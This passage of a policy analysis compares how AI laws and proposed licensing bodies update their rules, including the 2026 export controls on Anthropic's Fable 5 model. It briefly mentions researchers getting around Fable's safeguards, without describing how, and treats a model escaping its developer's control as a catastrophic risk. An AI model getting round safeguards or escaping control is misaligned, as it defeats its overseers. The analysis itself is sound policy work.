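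| Illinois | The same numbers | The legislature | Yearly from January 2029 | Advice | Definitions stay |

In every row of the table, the old rule stays in force if officials miss a review. It neither tightens nor lapses, so developers who like the current definition have no reason to hurry the officials.

The successful air-quality and ozone reviews combined a deadline imposed from outside with expert staff and the power to act. The EU has expert staff and the power to change its threshold, but no deadline for reviewing it. California set a deadline but did not give its department a permanent group of experts or the power to act. Among the states, New York comes closest to the full combination because its office will receive information regularly and can change some reporting duties itself.

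The EU and California could each fix much of this with a short amendment. European legislators could add the computation threshold to the list of things the Commission must check every year. California legislators could restore the attorney general's power to change the definitions, perhaps with limits on how much any number in them could change in one year.

### From Amodei's FAA to Anthropic's draft bill

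In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a federal agency like the FAA with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. Such an agency would be a licensing body if it closely copied the FAA's certification system.

Anthropic's later draft bill gives the government less control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft shared with members of Congress. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

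The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This would not be a licensing system, because developers could release models without permission.

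Regular outside reviews would help the government keep up with what models can do, but the list of three dangers is more rigid. If a model became dangerous in a fourth way, such as by helping someone make a chemical weapon, the Commerce Department could not ask for a halt on that ground until somebody changed the list. Under the bill, no other federal agency could suspend the model either.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would spare developers conflicting rules but remove another way to update the rules. New York and Illinois have just shown that states can pass AI laws in months, while Congress has passed no comparable law.

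### The Hassabis and administration plans

Hassabis's standards body has the fastest schedule of any proposal. It would update its tests every quarter, according to Business Standard. If each update took about a month, the tests would stay within one doubling of AI capabilities. The body could keep to this schedule because changes to its own test methods would need no vote or public comment.

The quarterly schedule does not cover who must take the tests or what happens to a model that fails. Hassabis has suggested that the plan "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. But participation would be voluntary at first. Wheeler, the former FCC chair, told TechCentral that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

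A review of up to 30 days before release is short compared with the review of a new drug application, but longer than the time between small updates. If developers alter their models almost weekly, as Ball notes, the body can't spend a month reviewing every version. It would need a rule about which changes count as a new model, and aviation regulators have found such rules hard to get right.

The Trump administration worked on a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, after it abruptly used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. Eastland and Cook reported in July that the White House chief of staff was reviewing a proposal for an AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the president had not yet seen it. Their sources compared the proposed regulator to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded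 body that oversees American stockbrokers and also inspired Hassabis.

FINRA's procedure for changing its rules is worth copying. FINRA files a proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and normally has 45 days to decide. The SEC can extend this to at most 240 days in total. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the change legally counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. An AI body with the same procedure could change most rules in under eight months, during which AI capabilities might grow fourfold.

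Automatic approval prevents the government from delaying a change by doing nothing. But it also gives the private body more influence, and AI companies would fund that body and hold some of its board seats. They could propose looser rules as well as stricter ones, and a short-staffed SEC might let either take effect.

### Bills and frameworks in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, goes further than most AI laws and proposals. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring, the commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need approval beforehand, as they would under a licence, but the government could act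 within days, which none of the three states can do.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still respond to a new danger before Congress did.

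Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October. It calls for enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). Continuous testing would give a regulator current evidence, but someone would also need the power to change the standards in response.

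Jayapal's framework would require a charter for every AI company and federal approval for high-risk systems before release. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would handle the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

The ten-year interval might suit questions about ownership and boards, which change slowly, but it would be far too long for reviewing model safety. The framework partly makes up for this with quarterly safety certifications from executives, and with inspectors who could order a shutdown at any time.

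If Congress voted on charters, their renewal would also depend on politics. Congress chartered a national bank for 20 years in 1791 and let the charter expire in 1811, when the House rejected renewal by one vote and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate against renewal. It chartered a second bank in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. A large AI company would have a strong reason to spend on congressional elections in the years before its charter expired.

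### How the schedules compare with AI progress

The table applies the drift formula to four of these schedules, with a doubling time of four months. The lags are fairly generous assumptions based on each procedure.

| Schedule | Review cycle | Lag | Growth before the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's tests | 3 months | 1 month | 2-fold |
| EU threshold, if the Commission checked it every year | 12 months | 9 months | About 38-fold |
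| EU threshold under the present law | No date | 9 months | No limit |
| California's definitions, if legislators acted on every report | 12 months | 12 months | 64-fold |

Training computation has doubled about every six months, which is slower than the growth in these capabilities. By that measure, California's definitions would fall behind by a factor of at most 16, still enough to change which models the law covers. The one-year lag alone accounts for fourfold growth, so California would gain more by letting someone change the definitions without a new statute than by asking for more frequent reports.

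The comparison makes Hassabis's plan look a little better than it should, since tests are easier to revise than legal definitions. A fairer comparison is with the EU's code of practice, which covers similar technical detail. The AI Office could commit to updating the recommended test methods every quarter without changing the Act.

### What is a licence, and what became of the proposals

None of the enacted laws creates a licensing body for frontier models. European developers have to notify the Commission but don't need its permission. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. But New York's requirement is a form of registration. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses,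 owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous.

The penalty for operating in New York without a statement is also light, at $1,000 a day on top of any fees owed. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, although the attorney general can seek larger penalties for some failures. The legislature could still turn the statement into a licence with a fairly short amendment giving the office grounds to refuse or suspend it.

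The federal proposals are at different stages, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Is it a licence? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's FAA-style agency | Yes, if it closely copied the FAA | An essay from June |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No, the government would need a court order | A private draft |
| Hassabis's standards body | Only if passing its tests became compulsory | A plan without a statute behind it |
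| The administration's FINRA-like regulator | Undecided in July | No statute |
| FRONTIER Act | No, it relies on audits and emergency orders | Introduced, and under revision |
| Great American AI Act | Only for the organisations that audit developers | A discussion draft |
| Cantwell's framework | No, it relies on standards and testing | A framework |
| Jayapal's charters | Yes, for companies and high-risk systems | A framework, not yet a bill |
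| MONITOR Act | Yes, for releasing advanced models | Introduced in December |

Hassabis had wanted the body he proposed to be running by the end of the year. The September accord with President Trump is voluntary, so developers still have no legal duty to pass any tests before a release.

The midterm elections in November improved the prospects of the stricter proposals. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Cantwell is well placed to chair the committee that would handle much of this legislation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI caucus, which plans to look into serious AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. If it does, its work could informally prompt revisions to the law.

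Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. These bills include the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would adjust a computation threshold every year. Trump could also veto them, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

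State law will therefore probably keep changing first. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a seat in Congress in November, so if the department proposes a new definition, another legislator will have to sponsor the bill.

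## What does flexibility cost?

The more easily a regulator can change a rule, the less anyone can rely on it. This matters most to companies that have to spend money now to comply. Quick revision also gives lobbyists and politicians more chances to get the rule they want.

### Why companies value stable rules

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that does what seems best at each moment can end up worse off than one that has bound itself to a rule. Suppose, for example, that a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist.

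A licensing body could face the same difficulty. It might announce that it will refuse any model without a certain safeguard. If several developers then spend billions training models without it, and customers are waiting, officials will be tempted to relax the requirement. Developers who expect this have less reason to build the safeguard. Or the body might promise not to restrict developers who report dangerous abilities in their own models. But once officials have read a report, they may think a restriction is best, so developers who doubt the promise will report less.

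*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, compares telephone companies in five countries to study how governments make such promises believable. Because a phone company can't move its cables elsewhere, a regulator can cut the company's prices until they barely cover running costs, and the company will keep operating, but it won't lay any more cables. In Jamaica, investment was weak under a regulator with wide discretion. It recovered after the government privatised the company in the late 1980s with a licence that promised shareholders a return of 17.5 to 20 percent. Britain instead barred the regulator from changing British Telecom's licence unless the company agreed or a separate competition authority found that the existing terms harmed the public.

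Commitment also had a drawback. Jamaica's licences gave the company a 25-year monopoly, and the government later had to negotiate its way out of them.

Frontier developers are less exposed than phone companies, because they can use their chips for other work or rent them out. But some spending pays off only under a particular rule. Suppose a cloud company could spend $100 million on protecting a data centre to the standard that licensed developers need. Those developers would pay the company an extra $45 million a year for three years, after which the equipment would need replacing. The regulator reviews the standard every year, and the company estimates a 30 percent chance each time that a new standard will make the work useless. The table ignores interest.

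| Expected income, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard stays fixed for three years | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 35 |
| It may change at each review, with immediate effect | 45 | 31.5 | 22 | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| It may change at each review, with a year's notice | 45 | 45 | 31.5 | 121.5 | 21.5 |

In the middle case the company abandons the project, and developers lose a secure place to train, even if the regulator would never have changed the standard. The company would break even if the chance of a change were about 29 percent. If it expected new standards to build on the old one instead of replacing it, it would probably go ahead.

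Duties that change are also harder to enforce. For years, the FCC did not normally punish broadcasters for a single swear word on live television. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy and applied it to programmes from 2002 and 2003. The Supreme Court overturned the resulting findings in 2012 because the broadcasters had not been given fair warning. An AI regulator that revised its rules every quarter would have to establish which version applied on the day of an alleged breach.

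### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration showed how fast a government can act against a frontier model when it has few rules to follow. An executive order on 2 June set up voluntary testing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that under its own text the order was not to be read as a licensing regime.

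Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer networks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

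| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use them, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 23 June | A legal-technology company that used Fable sued the government |
| 26 June | The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
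| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable |

The controls lasted 18 days. They covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Because it couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, it cut off Americans as well.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without notice and comment, and officials had mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

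Probably neither covers ordinary use of a model over the internet. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. No judge has settled the question. The company that sued dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

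Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that it had refused, and that the controls were a last resort (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later tested weaker models on the same task and reported that every one it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 model, could write the same attack code (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These were the company's own tests, but the government's letter contained no technical findings to compare them with.

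Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Outside critics mostly objected to the lack of such a process. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set the standards. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, yet it considered this "licensing system in disguise" worse in some ways, because a formal regulator would have to publish reasons and hear appeals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that private orders also leave other developers uninformed, so one whose model had the same flaw would not have known what to fix.

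The argument for the government is that it acted before anyone came to harm. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive because the law gives officials broad authority for this purpose. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But if weaker models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable for 18 days gave little protection, because an attacker could have used one of them.

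The negotiations that ended the controls were also private. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for research. Some of these commitments went well beyond addressing the reported flaw, and outsiders can't tell how much the company would have offered anyway. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the risk of another shutdown could hurt Anthropic's planned share offering. Nobody has measured whether the episode reduced investment in AI.

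### Who gains when officials reopen a rule

A formal review is more open than a private negotiation, but regulated companies usually outnumber the other participants. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the agency averaged 170 informal contacts with industry per rule and less than one with public-interest groups.

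Companies also seem to get more of what they ask for. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. It found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted but did not appear to do so for other groups.

This does not prove that companies capture agencies, meaning that they turn regulation to their own benefit at the public's expense. Businesses may simply send better evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They would require a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and evidence that the industry helped cause the shift. Few studies meet all three requirements. No one has compared similar rules with frequent and infrequent reviews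 either, so the claim that each extra review makes capture more likely is a reasonable inference with little direct evidence.

The inference is strongest where the people defending the public's interests can't attend every review. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of weakening a rule at each review, and nobody later reverses the change. The rule will probably survive one review intact, but over eight quarterly reviews the company has an 83 percent chance of weakening it at least once (1 − 0.8^8).

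Politicians can also use reviews, or stall them, as the overdue air-quality reviews show. Licence renewals are especially tempting to use. In September 1972, President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, several groups that included Nixon supporters had challenged the renewals of the company's two Florida stations. The stations kept their licences, but the publisher put the legal costs at more than $1 million.

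Some people saw the action against Fable the same way, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military use of its models. The defence secretary welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But OpenAI delayed the wider release of its next model later that month, reportedly at the White House's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. Because the government had no published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell a security decision from a political one.

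### What American law requires before a licence changes

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away property or liberty without due process. The Supreme Court has applied this to licences since at least 1971, when it ruled that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence without a suitable hearing. Judges weigh what the holder stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. A rule that covers a whole industry usually requires no individual hearings, so an AI regulator would have to give a developer more opportunity to respond when changing that developer's licence than when changing a rule for everyone.

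The main federal statute on agency procedure also protects licence holders. Before suspending or withdrawing a licence, an agency normally has to give written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. It can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires it. If a holder applies for renewal on time, the old licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides. A short licence term would therefore not guarantee that a dangerous model came off the market quickly, unless Congress wrote an exception.

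Emergency suspensions are lawful if a hearing follows promptly. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer's licence before a hearing, after one of his horses failed a drug test. But it found the state's procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

Two federal courts disagreed over how far these protections helped Anthropic when the Pentagon blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk", though the cases concerned government purchasing rather than licences. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had given it no notice or chance to reply. They had feared that Anthropic could switch off its model during a military operation, but the company could easily have shown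 that this was impossible. She also found that there was no emergency, since the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new model.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The court held that skipping the required procedure was a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November. Until the courts settle the matter, a developer can't be sure that a judge will require a hearing once the government cites national security.

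The courts also split on free speech. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. The appeals court thought the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, and saw no link to its public advocacy. A developer that lost a licence after criticising the government could make the same claim, but would have to prove that the criticism was the reason.

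A licensing system could also face the broader objection that it restricts speech, since judges distrust any law that requires permission to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films and held that a censor must quickly issue a licence or go to court, and that the court must decide promptly. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software, but it withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. The government then loosened its rules. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers are protected speech. A licence that depended on a model's hacking ability in tests would be much easier to defend than one that depended on whether officials liked its answers.

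### Testing the safeguards

A duty to give reasons would probably have helped most in June. With a written description of the flaw, Anthropic could have compared Fable with weaker models at the start, and other developers could have checked their own models. Publishing the technique would also have helped attackers, so a regulator should be able to give the developer the details privately and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. Officials can write respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, so someone independent has to test them. The two courts show how differently judges may do this.

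Notice periods protect investment, as the data-centre example shows. But a year is too long for most AI rules, because capabilities could grow eightfold in that time. The regulator could match the notice to the work involved, giving a few weeks for a new test method and perhaps six months for new buildings. It would also have to resist requests for more time, such as those the EU granted for its high-risk duties.

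Companies gain less from capturing a review if there is a limit on how far it can move a rule. Suppose officials may at most double or halve a computation threshold each quarter. A company that captured one review could do only modest damage, but capturing four in a row would let it raise the threshold 16-fold. Also limiting the change to fourfold per year would prevent that and still let the threshold keep up with the growth of training computation. Such limits would not help if the regulator needed to stop measuring computation altogether.

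Emergency orders should expire, though that alone would have changed little in June. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days. Under the same limit, the Fable order would have expired on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls. Requiring officials to defend the order before a judge within, say, three days would have brought out the evidence much sooner and stopped them from renewing the order by themselves. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because presidents kept renewing it.

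Legislators can also make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Congress did this for household appliances, whose efficiency standards the Energy Department may raise but not lower. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient than the old minimum. The next administration tried to cut the increase to 20 percent, and in 2004 a court stopped it. A one-way rule protects manufacturers who have already invested in meeting the stricter standard, and it makes lobbying for a weaker one pointless.

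A rule that lets an agency tighten restrictions but never loosen them suits frontier AI less well. Regulators will make mistakes with such a new technology, and an agency that could never undo a restriction might hesitate to impose one on early evidence. Making rules easier to loosen would be riskier, because a developer could publish a model's weights during a lax period and nobody could recall them. Congress could instead let the regulator tighten a rule quickly for a few months, then require the full procedure for any permanent change in either direction. The regulator should need the strongest evidence before it lets a developer publish weights.
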